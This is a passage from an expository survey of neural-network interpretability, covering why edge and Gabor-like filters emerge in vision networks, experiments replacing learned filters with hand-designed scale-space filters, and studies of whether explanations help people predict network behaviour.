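Phonetic knowledge was once used to design speech recognizers. The builders of wav2vec 2.0 didn't need it, but researchers have needed it to explain the model. Choi and colleagues found the voicing direction by comparing sounds that phoneticians had already classed as voiced or voiceless, and every purity score requires phone labels. The findings therefore depend partly on the categories researchers started with, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one system of phonetic features.

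Still, the results support phonetics as a description of speech. A network can fail to organize sounds by phone, as the 2016 experiment showed, and log-mel spectrograms fail the arithmetic test completely. Networks trained to predict missing speech organized it largely by the distinctions linguists use, which suggests that those distinctions capture much of what is predictable in speech. This is better evidence for the demand for knowledge of perception than a mel-like filterbank is, although it does not show that infants learn in the same way.

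Finding phonetic units inside speech networks is weaker support for phonetics as an explanation of how a recognizer works. Engineers in the 1980s already had roughly the right units, but they lacked a workable procedure for getting from a sound wave to those units despite differences between speakers and the influence of neighbouring sounds. Training now produces such a procedure, but the studies of phones mostly show where in the network its results appear. They don't yet explain, step by step, how a network tells a /p/ from a /b/ using the puff of air and the moment when the vocal folds start to vibrate.

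## Why training produces edge detectors: theory and control experiments

A first-layer filter acts directly on pixels, and researchers can measure how the pixels in photographs vary. They can therefore explain edge detectors in vision networks better than phonetic categories deep inside speech networks. Three explanations compete:

- Edge filters are the best first step in recognizing objects, so any training that reduces errors will arrive at them.
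- Edge filters follow from the statistics of natural images, whatever the images are used for.
- Edge filters follow from the way gradient descent changes weights, even when other filters would work equally well.

More than one of these explanations could be partly true. Researchers have tested them by removing the recognition task, randomizing the labels and changing the images.

### Edge filters without a recognition task

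Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a dictionary of 192 patterns, without labels, to rebuild patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. They used sparse coding, the method that later appeared in LeCun's slides, and minimized the same kind of sum, with one term for the reconstruction error and one for the use of coefficients. Neither term refers to edges or objects. If the second term adds up absolute values, coefficients of 3 and 4 contribute 7, while 5 and 0 contribute only 5, although the squares add up to 25 in both cases. Minimizing the sum therefore favours patterns that can describe a patch with a few large coefficients.

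After training on about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns were short, oriented stripes of various widths. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells in the visual cortex. When Olshausen and Field instead used artificial images built from a few scattered pixels, the program learned single pixels, and when they used images built from a few full-width gratings, it learned gratings. Sparse coding has no built-in preference for edges, so the stripes must reflect something in the photographs.

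Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, got similar filters from a different objective. They wanted filters whose outputs were statistically independent, so that knowing one output would reveal nothing about the others. Their program applied 144 filters to patches of 12 by 12 pixels, squashed each output into the range from 0 to 1, and maximized the joint entropy of the results y₁, y₂ and so on:

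H(y₁, y₂, …) = Σ H(yᵢ) − I(y₁, y₂, …)

H(yᵢ) is larger when an output spreads more evenly over its range, and I is the information the outputs share. Maximizing the whole expression therefore favours outputs that use their full range without repeating one another. Most of the resulting filters were oriented, and some resembled Gabor filters. This fitted the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's proposal that edge detectors in the brain might reduce redundancy, because an edge makes many pixels change together.

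Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) found in *Natural Image Coding in V1* that oriented filters removed only about 3% more redundancy from image patches than randomly chosen filters with uncorrelated outputs. For storing an image compactly at a given accuracy, oriented filters did worse than principal components, the patterns that capture the most variation among the patches. These results weaken the argument that brains have edge detectors because such detectors encode images efficiently.

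The 1996 and 1997 experiments show that edge filters can develop without a recognition task. But they don't explain why a network trained on labels also develops them, since its training doesn't explicitly reward sparse or independent outputs.

### Random labels and frozen filters

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested whether networks learn these filters because they help with recognition. To compare first layers with different numbers of filters in different orders, they defined an energy profile. They first found the principal components of the training patches. In photographs these are approximately waves, and the coarse ones are much stronger than the fine ones. For K filters wₖ and a component uᵢ, the profile is

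eᵢ² = (1/K) Σ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the filters and wₖ · uᵢ is the filter's output when the component itself is the input. So eᵢ measures how strongly the filters as a group respond to component i. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, the profile has 27 numbers.

Random filters have a nearly flat profile. After training, the filters respond most to intermediate frequencies and less to very coarse or very fine patterns. Chowers and Weiss trained the convolutional network VGG11 on two sets of small photographs and on CelebA, a set of faces, and computed the correlations between profiles:

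| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18, another design | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The most surprising result is that a network trained on random labels develops nearly the same balance of frequencies in its first layer as one trained on correct labels. With random labels, the network can only memorize its training images, because the images in each category have nothing in common that it could learn to recognize.

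Chowers and Weiss also froze the first layer at its random starting values and trained only the later layers. In deep VGG networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy hardly changed, so the later layers could evidently compensate. This would be more surprising with larger filters. VGG's first layer turns each patch of 27 numbers into 64 outputs, so random filters probably discard little. The first layer of the 2012 ImageNet network turns each patch of 363 numbers into only 96 outputs, so random filters might lose much more.

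### How gradient descent changes the balance of frequencies

To explain the common profile, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network, with one layer of filters, no nonlinear step and an output averaged over the image. In this network, gradient descent changes the response to each principal component separately. Let λ be the strength of a component in the training patches, η the learning rate, b the association between the component and the labels, and w the average filter's response to the component. Each training step replaces w with

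w − η(λ²w − b)

If w starts at zero, then after t steps it equals b(1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ)/λ². Chowers and Weiss assume that the labels have no real association with any single component. In a finite training set, b is then a chance association whose typical size is proportional to λ. This gives the energy profile, apart from a constant factor and a small contribution from the starting weights:

e ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ| / λ

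Take a strong component with λ = 1 and a weak one with λ = 0.1, and a learning rate of 0.5:

| Training steps | Response to strong component | Response to weak component | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 to 1 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1 to 2.2 |
| No limit | 1.0 | 10 | 1 to 10 |

If training continued indefinitely, the filters would respond ten times as strongly to the component that is ten times weaker, so both would contribute equally to the output. This is called whitening. Real training stops well before this point. By then the filters have evened out the stronger, coarser components but not the finest ones, which explains the peak at intermediate frequencies.

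Although real networks are nonlinear, they behave much as the formula predicts. The correlation between the formula's predictions and the networks' profiles averaged 0.90 for networks trained on ImageNet, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA, compared with 0.1 for random weights. Chowers and Weiss chose the value of t that fitted each network best, which improves the match. But they also found direct signs of partial whitening, as learned filters reduced the correlation between colour values ten pixels apart from above 0.5 in the original images to around 0.2.

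Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, Chowers and Weiss relabelled CIFAR-10 according to how much of one component each picture contained. For a component in the middle of the range, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels fell to about zero. In the second, they strengthened one component in every picture and kept the original labels, and the profile changed as the formula predicts. So labels can affect the balance of frequencies, but ordinary categories barely do, because a picture of a ship doesn't reliably contain more of any one component than a picture of a dog.

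These results are strong evidence against the idea that networks share this balance because recognition requires it. The balance could still be useful, for example by making training faster. But in the simplified network it comes entirely from fitting chance associations, so its appearance is not evidence that the network has learned anything about objects.

### Whitening does not determine the shape of a filter

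The energy profile describes a whole set of filters, and very different sets can have the same profile. For example, if two filters have uncorrelated outputs p and q of equal variance, we can replace them with filters that compute (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. The new outputs are also uncorrelated and have the same variance, but the new filters may look quite different.

Bell and Sejnowski compared three sets of filters that whiten photographs equally well. The principal components are waves that cover the whole image patch, the second set are round spots with surrounds of the opposite sign, and the independent components are edge filters. The formula of Chowers and Weiss therefore can't explain why trained networks have edge filters instead of spots or full-width waves.

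Correlations between pairs of pixels depend on the strength of each wave in an image but contain no information about how the waves line up. Edges depend on this alignment, because a sharp edge is a sum of many waves that rise at the same place. Olshausen and Field point out that randomizing the alignment turns a photograph into noise but leaves the principal components looking the same.

Ingrosso and Goldt tested whether networks depend on this extra structure in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022). They trained a two-layer network on artificial images with sharp edges. Each unit received the whole image, but many units came to respond to only a small region. Ingrosso and Goldt then replaced the images with random ones that had the same correlations between pixels but no further structure. The units no longer specialized in small regions, and their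 weights became mixtures of waves that covered the whole image.

In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) worked out how a localized receptive field forms in a single unit. The unit had to distinguish rows of pixels with short-range correlations from rows with long-range ones. If most pixel values lie near two extremes, as in a picture of only black and white, large weights grow faster than small ones and the weights concentrate in one small region. If most values lie near the average and a few are extreme, the weights form a wave. Their equations predicted exactly where the region would form in 26 of 28 runs.

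This explains why a filter might cover a small region even when training doesn't reward sparseness, but not why it should have an orientation. Lufkin and colleagues acknowledge that their filters had none. They also found that, on some data, independent component analysis produced filters confined to small regions while their networks did not, so the two methods can't be equivalent.

The evidence from full-sized networks is more indirect. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) tracked the first-layer outputs of three convolutional networks during training on ImageNet. At the start, the outputs roughly followed a bell curve. Between about 1,000 and 10,000 steps, large outputs became much more common than in a bell curve, as Gabor-like filters formed. Independent component analysis is designed to find filters whose outputs depart from a bell curve, so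 gradient descent may be using the same structure in photographs.

However, the timing doesn't establish a cause. Lufkin and colleagues constructed data on which a unit's outputs are distributed very far from a bell curve, yet its weights still form a wave. Ricci and colleagues themselves describe the emergence of these filters in deep networks as a key question for theory.

Training on photographs by gradient descent does not always produce oriented filters either. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, filters trained with the three learning rules other than backpropagation were hardly more striped than random weights. Architecture also matters. Bertoni and colleagues placed a single filter at the front of their network, and it became round.

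### Proofs that start from invariance

A recognizer should usually give the same answer when an object moves. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that this requirement alone can force a network to use waves, whatever images it is trained on.

Take four pixels a, b, c and d arranged in a ring, and two filters, [1, 0, −1, 0] and [0, 1, 0, −1]. These are samples of a cosine and a sine. Squaring both outputs and adding them gives

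(a − c)² + (b − d)²

If every pixel value moves one place around the ring, the two terms swap and the total stays the same. Waves clearly give this invariance. Marchetti and colleagues proved the converse, that in certain kinds of model the weights must be waves of this type if no shift changes the output. For other symmetries, the weights take the corresponding form. A network trained to ignore rotations, for example, learned patterns that repeat around a circle.

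The proof doesn't depend on image statistics, so it gives another reason for stripes to appear. But it applies to exact symmetries, such as shifts around a ring, and only to a limited extent to ordinary deep networks. The waves it predicts also extend across the whole input, whereas Gabor filters fade out. Marchetti and colleagues describe Gabor filters as localized versions of these waves, but the proof doesn't explain why the filters are localized.

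### Average gradient outer products

Another line of theory relates a layer's filters to the inputs that most affect the network's answers. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues proposed it for fully connected networks in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). For each training example, they compute the gradient, a list of how much the output would change if each input number increased slightly. Multiplying every pair of entries in this list gives a table called the outer product, and they average the tables over all the examples. If W contains the layer's filters as rows, their claim is that

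WᵀW ∝ average of (gradient × gradientᵀ)

Suppose a model's output is x₃ − x₁, the difference between the outer two of three pixels. Its gradient is always (−1, 0, 1), so the average table is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **x₂** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **x₃** | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The main pattern in this table, its top eigenvector, is the edge filter [-1, 0, 1] up to a scale factor. If a layer's only filter is [-1, 0, 1], its WᵀW is exactly this table.

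*Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to image patches. The two sides of the formula had a correlation above 0.9 in every convolutional layer of AlexNet and VGG13. Some agreement is automatic, because the gradient reaches the pixels through the same filters, but the correlations were lower before training.

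Beaglehole and colleagues' experiment with kernel machines is more convincing. A kernel machine classifies a new image by its similarity to the training images, and normally the measure of similarity is fixed. They trained one, computed its average table, used the table to change how much each pattern of pixels counted towards similarity, and repeated the process. On photographs of house numbers, the main patterns in the table came to resemble edge detectors, and they also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on the house numbers rose from 81.4% to 85.0%, compared with 84.5% for a convolutional network. On CIFAR-100, accuracy did not change. Edge detectors can therefore emerge without a neural network or filters trained by backpropagation.

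Beaglehole and colleagues concluded that edge detectors come from "the underlying nature of the task" and not from a particular architecture. The kernel experiment supports the claim about architecture, but it can't separate the effect of the task from that of the images, because the machine learned from correctly labelled photographs. The random-label experiment separates the two and suggests that the images matter more, at least for the balance of frequencies.

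The formula was an educated guess supported by experiments. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) derived an alternative from the conditions that hold once training has converged. The new formula matches learned features more closely and explains why the earlier one usually works. Both formulas relate a model's features to quantities computed from the trained model, so they don't by themselves explain why the model's answers came to depend on edges.

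### What shared filters are evidence for

The evidence has weakened the explanation based on recognition more than the others. Edge filters may still help a recognizer, especially when its filters are large or its training data are scarce, but networks can learn them without that benefit. Image statistics are clearly part of the cause, and through gradient descent they can shape the filters even when the labels are meaningless. No theory yet derives the full shape of a Gabor filter, including its orientation, from ordinary training of a deep network on photographs.

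Shared filters may therefore be better evidence about images and training than about how recognition is done. A network trained on random labels can't recognize anything new, yet its first layer has almost the same energy profile as a working recognizer's. So an animal and a network could both develop edge detectors from seeing similar scenes, yet use them in entirely different ways to recognize a leopard.

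## Experiments that put hand-designed filters back into networks

If learned filters match the ones people designed, replacing a trained network's filters with hand-designed ones should reduce its accuracy only slightly. This is a stricter test than comparing pictures of weights. Researchers recently made this replacement in nearly every layer of a modern vision network, and accuracy fell by a fraction of a percentage point. The same experiments show that these filters make up only a small part of the network.

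### Filtering and mixing as separate steps

The layers of a convolutional network pass on stacks of images, called channels. An ordinary convolutional layer has a separate filter for each pair of input and output channels. With C input channels, C output channels and filters of k by k pixels, the layer has k²C² weights, and the same weights combine both neighbouring pixels and different channels.

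A depthwise-separable network filters the channels and combines them in separate steps. It first applies one k-by-k filter to each of the C channels, which takes k²C weights. Then, at each position, it computes C weighted sums across the channels, which takes another C² weights. With 96 channels and 7-by-7 filters, an ordinary convolutional layer has 451,584 weights and a separable one has 13,920.

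Engineers adopted the depthwise-separable design to save computation, but it also makes the filters easier to read. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) compared filters from ordinary and depthwise-separable networks. The ordinary networks' filters, sampled across all layers, appeared to have no pattern, while the depthwise-separable networks' filters had clear, recurring shapes all the way to the last layer.

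Suppose a channel in a late layer measures how furry each part of the picture is, with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 along a row. The filter [-1, 0, 1] gives 0, 1, 1, 0, so it marks where the fur begins. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 work similarly, with texture in place of fur. An edge filter deep in a network can therefore find the border of anything a channel represents, but the filter's weights don't show what that is.

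### Filters derived from axioms

The designed filters in these experiments come from scale-space theory, which goes back to work by Iijima in 1962 and Koenderink in 1984. Objects appear in pictures at many sizes, so a vision system needs versions of the image at many degrees of blur. Scale-space theorists specify what a good blur should do and derive the filter from those requirements.

One requirement is that the blur treats all positions and directions alike. Another is that more blurring never creates structure that was not there before. Take a row of pixels with one bright point: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The filter [½, 0, ½] turns it into 0, ½, 0, ½, 0, which has two peaks where there was one, so it fails. The filter [¼, ½, ¼] gives 0, ¼, ½, ¼, 0 and keeps a single peak. For continuous images, the standard requirements leave only the bell curve, or Gaussian:

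g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) / 2πσ²

The width σ sets the amount of blur. The theory also allows the derivatives of this function, which measure how the blurred image changes across space. The first horizontal derivative is −(x/σ²) · g(x, y), a smooth version of [-1, 0, 1]. Subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one gives a spot surrounded by a ring of the opposite sign.

This derivation uses no training data or animal recordings, but the resulting filters match recorded cells in the retina and visual cortex fairly well. It applies only to the first layer of a vision system. Several groups had built networks with Gaussian derivatives in later layers, but the theory did not establish that later layers should use them.

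### From millions of filters to eight

Babaiee and colleagues trained an autoencoder on more than a million 7-by-7 depthwise filters to find out how many kinds there are. The autoencoder compressed each filter into a single number between 0 and 1, then rebuilt the filter from that number. The researchers decoded a series of numbers from 0 to 1 to produce a spectrum of typical filters, which they divided by eye into ten groups. Most of the groups resembled a spot with a surround, or its first or second derivative.

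The researchers counted a filter as matched if its correlation with some filter on this spectrum was above 0.7. By that measure they matched 97% of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a convolutional network with 28 million weights, but only 81% in HorNet and 57% in ConvMixer. The threshold is lenient, since a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation among a filter's weights unexplained. Two of the ten groups were new and contain cross-shaped filters, which make up almost all of the common patterns in the last layer of ConvNeXt V2. The researchers have no exact formula for these filters and don't know what causes them.

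Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues next tested, in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), whether the filters depend on what a network has learned to recognize. They divided ImageNet into man-made and natural objects and trained one network on the man-made objects. They then copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them, and trained everything else on the natural objects. The new network was right 86.9% of the time, the same as one that had learned its own filters. Shuffling the copied filters among the layers lowered this only to 86.2%, and repeating the filters from just the first three layers throughout the network did not lower it.

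The number of training pictures seemed to matter more than their subject. A small ConvNeXt classified cat and dog breeds better with frozen filters from a network trained on food photographs than with filters from a network trained on pet photographs. The food dataset had about 20 times as many training pictures.

In a third study, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) reduced the set to eight filters. They took 50 filters from an autoencoder's spectrum and replaced each filter f in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its closest match of the form a·f′ + b, where f′ is one of the 50 and a and b are single numbers. Then they removed candidates one at a time, choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly steady until about eight were left and then fell sharply. A second search among close variants of the best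 candidates produced the final set.

With these eight filters swapped in and no further training, the network's accuracy on ImageNet (the share of images for which its first guess is correct) fell from 83.0% to 76.7%. With eight random filters, it was 0.10%, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. Babaiee and colleagues found the eight filters in one network, but HorNet Tiny's accuracy with them fell by a similar amount, from 82.3% to 76.0%.

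### Replacing the eight with formulas

Tony Lindeberg, who developed much of scale-space theory, then worked with two members of the group to replace the eight learned filters with formulas. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, describe them as follows:

- Four subtract neighbouring pixels after a slight blur, two from side to side and two up and down. They sit about half a pixel off centre.
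- Two are wider first derivatives, one horizontal and one vertical.
- One sharpens, by raising the centre relative to its surroundings.
- One is a plain Gaussian blur.

None of the edge filters is diagonal, but a weighted sum of a horizontal and a vertical derivative gives the derivative in any direction. However, a depthwise-separable network has just one filter per channel, so it can only form such a sum from different channels.

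Each formula has one or two widths, and Lindeberg and colleagues tried six ways of fitting them. The best method chose widths that spread the formula's weights as widely as the learned filter's. They then froze the resulting filters and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet for 300 epochs. The training figures in the table are averages of three runs.

| Filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | Accuracy after training with them | Accuracy when swapped in without retraining |
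|---|---|---|
| 6,624 learned filters | 82.79% | does not apply |
| Eight learned filters, frozen | 82.70% | 76.7% |
| Eight theoretical filters, frozen | 82.55% | 65.70% |
| Eight theoretical filters with trainable widths | 82.61% | not reported |

After training, the theoretical filters lower accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point, or about 125 of the 50,000 test images. Without retraining, they lower it by about 17 points, 11 more than the eight learned filters do. The formulas therefore differ from the learned filters in ways that reduce the accuracy of a network already tuned to the learned ones, but a network that can adjust its other weights recovers nearly all of the loss.

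The runs also relied on earlier training. Every weight outside the depthwise filters started from a version of the network that had already learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Lindeberg and colleagues also chose which of the eight types each channel should get by finding the closest match in a fully trained network. An engineer with only the theory would have had neither the pretrained weights nor the matches. The small effect of shuffling filters among layers suggests that the choice of type may not matter much, but the shuffled filters were learned and kept their original proportions.

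Surprisingly, only 1,533 of the 6,624 filters, or 23%, measure a change in one direction, as edge detectors do. Another 4,176 are plain blurs, and 915 are sharpening filters. The fitted blur is very narrow, with about half its weight on the central pixel, so many channels pass through this step with little change.

### How much any filter would do

Networks can compensate for filters much worse than hand-designed ones. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze all the spatial filters of several networks at random values and trained the remaining weights. On ImageNet, most of the networks lost between 3 and 8 percentage points of accuracy, but ResNet-18 lost 35.

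The networks that performed well mix channels soon after filtering, and ResNet-18 does not. With enough random filters on the same input, mixing can produce any filter. For example, [2, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 2] are both poor edge detectors, but subtracting the first one's output from the second's gives the output of [-1, 0, 1]. In a small network modified to have 128 times as many filters to mix, random frozen filters did slightly better on CIFAR-10 than ordinary learned ones, 91.9% against 91.6%. Gavrikov and Keuper think freezing the filters prevented overfitting.

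The 0.10% for eight random filters is therefore a misleading baseline for the networks trained with frozen filters, because it comes from a network that could not adapt to them. A fairer guess is that good filters add several percentage points of accuracy. They may add more in ConvNeXt, which was not tested, since Gavrikov and Keuper found that learning the filters helps more when they are larger.

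Filters other than these eight can also work well. In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) drew random filters from a distribution they built from Gaussians, without using any trained network. In these filters, neighbouring weights tend to be similar and the largest weights tend to be near the centre. In some cases, networks that kept these filters frozen did better than networks that trained their filters from an ordinary random start. *Neural Echos* (2024) also reports higher ImageNet accuracy for networks that start with filters modelled on receptive fields in the retina. Having several kinds of smooth, centred filters may matter more than using any particular formula.

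### The weights that rediscovery leaves out

In a ConvNeXt block, the mixing step expands the channels from C to 4C, applies a nonlinear function, and reduces them back to C. This step uses 8C² weights, compared with 49C for the 7 by 7 filters.

| | Weights in spatial filters | Weights in channel mixing | Share in filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block with 96 channels | 4,704 | 73,728 | 6.0% |
| Block with 768 channels | 37,632 | 4,718,592 | 0.8% |
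| All 18 blocks of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 324,576 | 25,878,528 | 1.2% |

A count of weights is only a rough guide to importance, since a network with the wrong 1.2% doesn't work at all. But the filters can be nearly the same in a network that recognizes food and one that recognizes pets, so the differences between those networks must lie almost entirely in the mixing weights and the final classifier. The mixing weights determine whether a channel responds to fur or to the rim of a wheel, and which combination of channels counts as a leopard. Scale-space theory doesn't explain these weights, and the networks in the frozen-filter experiments learned all of them. The hand-written curve circuits are a rare case in which researchers chose such weights themselves.

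Babaiee and colleagues also tried copying and freezing the mixing weights instead of the filters. On photographs of food, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 63.6%. The copied weights came from a network trained on the same photographs, so they should have suited the task perfectly. Babaiee and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell because freezing the mixing weights makes the remaining weights hard to train. The drop therefore doesn't establish that mixing weights are specialized and filters are general.

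### Wavelets and Gabor filters at the front

Scattering networks have the same division of labour, but derived from mathematics. Joan Bruna and Stéphane Mallat described how to use them for images in 2013. A scattering network applies a fixed bank of wavelets, short waves much like Gabor filters. It then takes the absolute value of each output and averages it over a region. Averaging discards fine detail, so the network also repeats these steps on the unaveraged absolute values. Mallat proved that a small distortion of the image can change the result only slightly. A designer can guarantee this in advance because every filter is known.

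Scattering worked very well on handwritten digits but did much worse than trained networks on ImageNet. Edouard Oyallon and colleagues narrowed the gap in 2017 by putting trained layers on top of it. When those layers only mixed channels within small regions, the system was about as accurate as the 2012 ImageNet network. With a modern trained network on top, it was comparable to ResNet-18. In 2021 John Zarka, Florentin Guth and Mallat matched ResNet-18 with fixed wavelets throughout and learned mixing between them. The eight-filter studies therefore extend an older finding to a stronger network. Researchers in both lines of work found that people can design the spatial filters, but they have not found a way to design the mixing by hand.

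A Gabor layer is a compromise like LEAF's filters for sound. Training adjusts each filter's settings, but the filter remains a Gabor function. Alekseev and Bobe built their GaborNet this way and reported better results than ordinary networks on several datasets. In 2020 Juan Pérez and colleagues found that Gabor layers also made networks somewhat harder to fool with adversarial examples, images with tiny changes calculated to cause a mistake. They used the formula for the filters to calculate a limit on how much a change in the image can alter a layer's output, and then used this limit in training.

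VOneNet, which Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues introduced in 2020, copies the brain more closely. Its front end has fixed Gabor filters whose settings follow measurements of cells in the visual cortex of monkeys. Some of its outputs imitate simple cells and others complex cells, and it adds random noise like that of real neurons. With this front end, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from about 76% to 72% on ordinary ImageNet pictures but rose from about 16% to 51% under a set of adversarial attacks. On pictures with blur, fog and similar damage, accuracy rose by only about one point. A good part of the protection came from the noise rather than the Gabor filters.

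The VOneNet results also show that two networks can score within a few points of each other on clean images and fail very differently on altered ones. Lindeberg and colleagues compared only accuracy on ImageNet, so their result does not establish that a network with theoretical filters makes the same mistakes as the original.

Hand-designed filters may help most when objects change size. If a picture is doubled in size, a Gaussian derivative filter of twice the width gives the same response as before, apart from a known factor. *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (2026) describes networks that run copies of the same layers at several filter widths. On rescaled test pictures, the copies that responded most had filter widths proportional to the size of the objects, as the theory predicts. A version that separates filtering from mixing channels behaved the same way with several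 times fewer weights. This is a modest example of predicting a network's behaviour from its design, since the pictures were small and the prediction covers only changes of size.

### HOG, SIFT and part models as networks

Hand-built recognizers can themselves be written as convolutional networks. In 2015 Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi rewrote HOG and a version of SIFT computed on a regular grid as network layers, so they could reconstruct images by running them backwards. HOG becomes a layer of filters, a nonlinear function that sorts edges by direction, pooling over cells and a layer that evens out the contrast. These are all familiar parts of convolutional networks, except that the nonlinear function is more complicated than max(0, x).

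The same year, Ross Girshick, Forrest Iandola, Trevor Darrell and Jitendra Malik did this for deformable part models, the leading detectors before 2012. These models score an object's parts near their expected positions and subtract a penalty for each part that has moved. If a wheel detector gives 2.5 at the expected position and 5 two pixels away, and the penalty is half the squared distance, the second position has the higher score, 5 − 2 = 3. Max pooling is the same operation without a gradual penalty. Girshick and his colleagues then replaced HOG with learned features, and the detector improved considerably.

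These constructions weaken the idea that convolutional networks are opaque by nature. HOG is just as easy to explain when it is written as a network, so the objection applies better to learned weights.

### Edge detectors without shape

In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built BagNet, a network that cannot recognize objects by their outlines, as one might expect a network full of edge detectors to do. It scores each patch of 33 by 33 pixels separately for every category, then averages the scores. Rearranging the patches would not change the average, so the overall shape of an object cannot affect the answer.

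BagNet's five best guesses included the right label for 87.6% of ImageNet images, better than the winning entry of 2012. It resembles the older "visual words" systems, which counted local patterns and ignored their arrangement. A person can see exactly how much each patch contributed, and this helped Brendel and Bethge find some unexpected cues. The network recognized a tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a green background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. But a deep trained network still produces the scores for each patch, so BagNet doesn't explain why a patch counts as evidence.

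Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested ordinary networks the same year with pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a ResNet-50 only 22%. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures whose textures had been replaced with those of random paintings chose the shape 81% of the time, so how the network used its edge detectors depended on the training pictures.

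In 2025 Tom Burgert and colleagues disputed the word "texture", arguing that forcing a network to choose between two cues measures which one it prefers, not how much it needs either. They removed shape, texture or colour one at a time and found that convolutional networks trained on everyday photographs depended mostly on local shape, such as short pieces of outline. Newer designs, including ConvNeXt, depended on it less. The reliance on local shape fits BagNet, since a 33-pixel patch has room for a piece of an outline but rarely for a whole one.

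Another 2025 study, by Paul Gavrikov and colleagues, tested models that answer questions about pictures in words. They raised one model's share of shape answers from 49% to 72% by changing only the wording of the question. The pictures and the model's filters stayed the same, so a complete list of its edge detectors, with a formula for each, would not have been enough to predict which answer it would give.

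## Tests of whether explanations help people predict a network

Some researchers wanted to predict when a recognizer would fail, and predictions are easy to score. A person guesses what a network will do, first without an explanation and then with one, and the change in accuracy shows how much the explanation helped. The property being tested is usually called simulatability. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), DARPA's programme defined it as a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation.

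*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and guesses the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees how the model handled one input and guesses what it will do when the input changes.

### Guessing which picture excites a unit

By 2020 feature visualization, which generates an image that excites a unit as strongly as possible, was a standard tool for interpreting vision networks. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested it on ten people in a laboratory. For each unit of InceptionV1, participants saw examples that excited it strongly and others that excited it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more, so guessing would be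 right 50% of the time. Participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were generated images and 92% of the time when they were ordinary photographs.

In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% and 91%. People who worked with neural networks did no better than laypeople, and units that experts had picked as especially clear were not significantly easier to predict than randomly chosen ones.

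The photographs were meant only as a baseline. Supporters of feature visualization had expected generated images to be more precise, because a photograph of a dog's eye usually includes the rest of the face and can't show which part matters. The comparison may favour photographs, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it responds to natural images. They also made the task as easy as they could by taking the two test photographs from opposite ends of the unit's activation range, but they write that they often couldn't see how participants had found the right answer.

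In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) recruited 323 people online for a harder task. They made two versions of a photograph that strongly excited a unit, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. In one version the square was placed to reduce the unit's response as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the version that still excited the unit. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, covering the eyes should reduce its response far more than covering the grass.

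Participants who saw no examples were right 60% of the time. Generated images raised this to 67%, and photographs and other kinds of examples did about equally well. Always choosing the version in which the main object was still visible scored 63%, without any information about the unit. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the public. The examples helped, but most of the participants' success came from what they could guess about a photograph without them.

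### Larger and better networks

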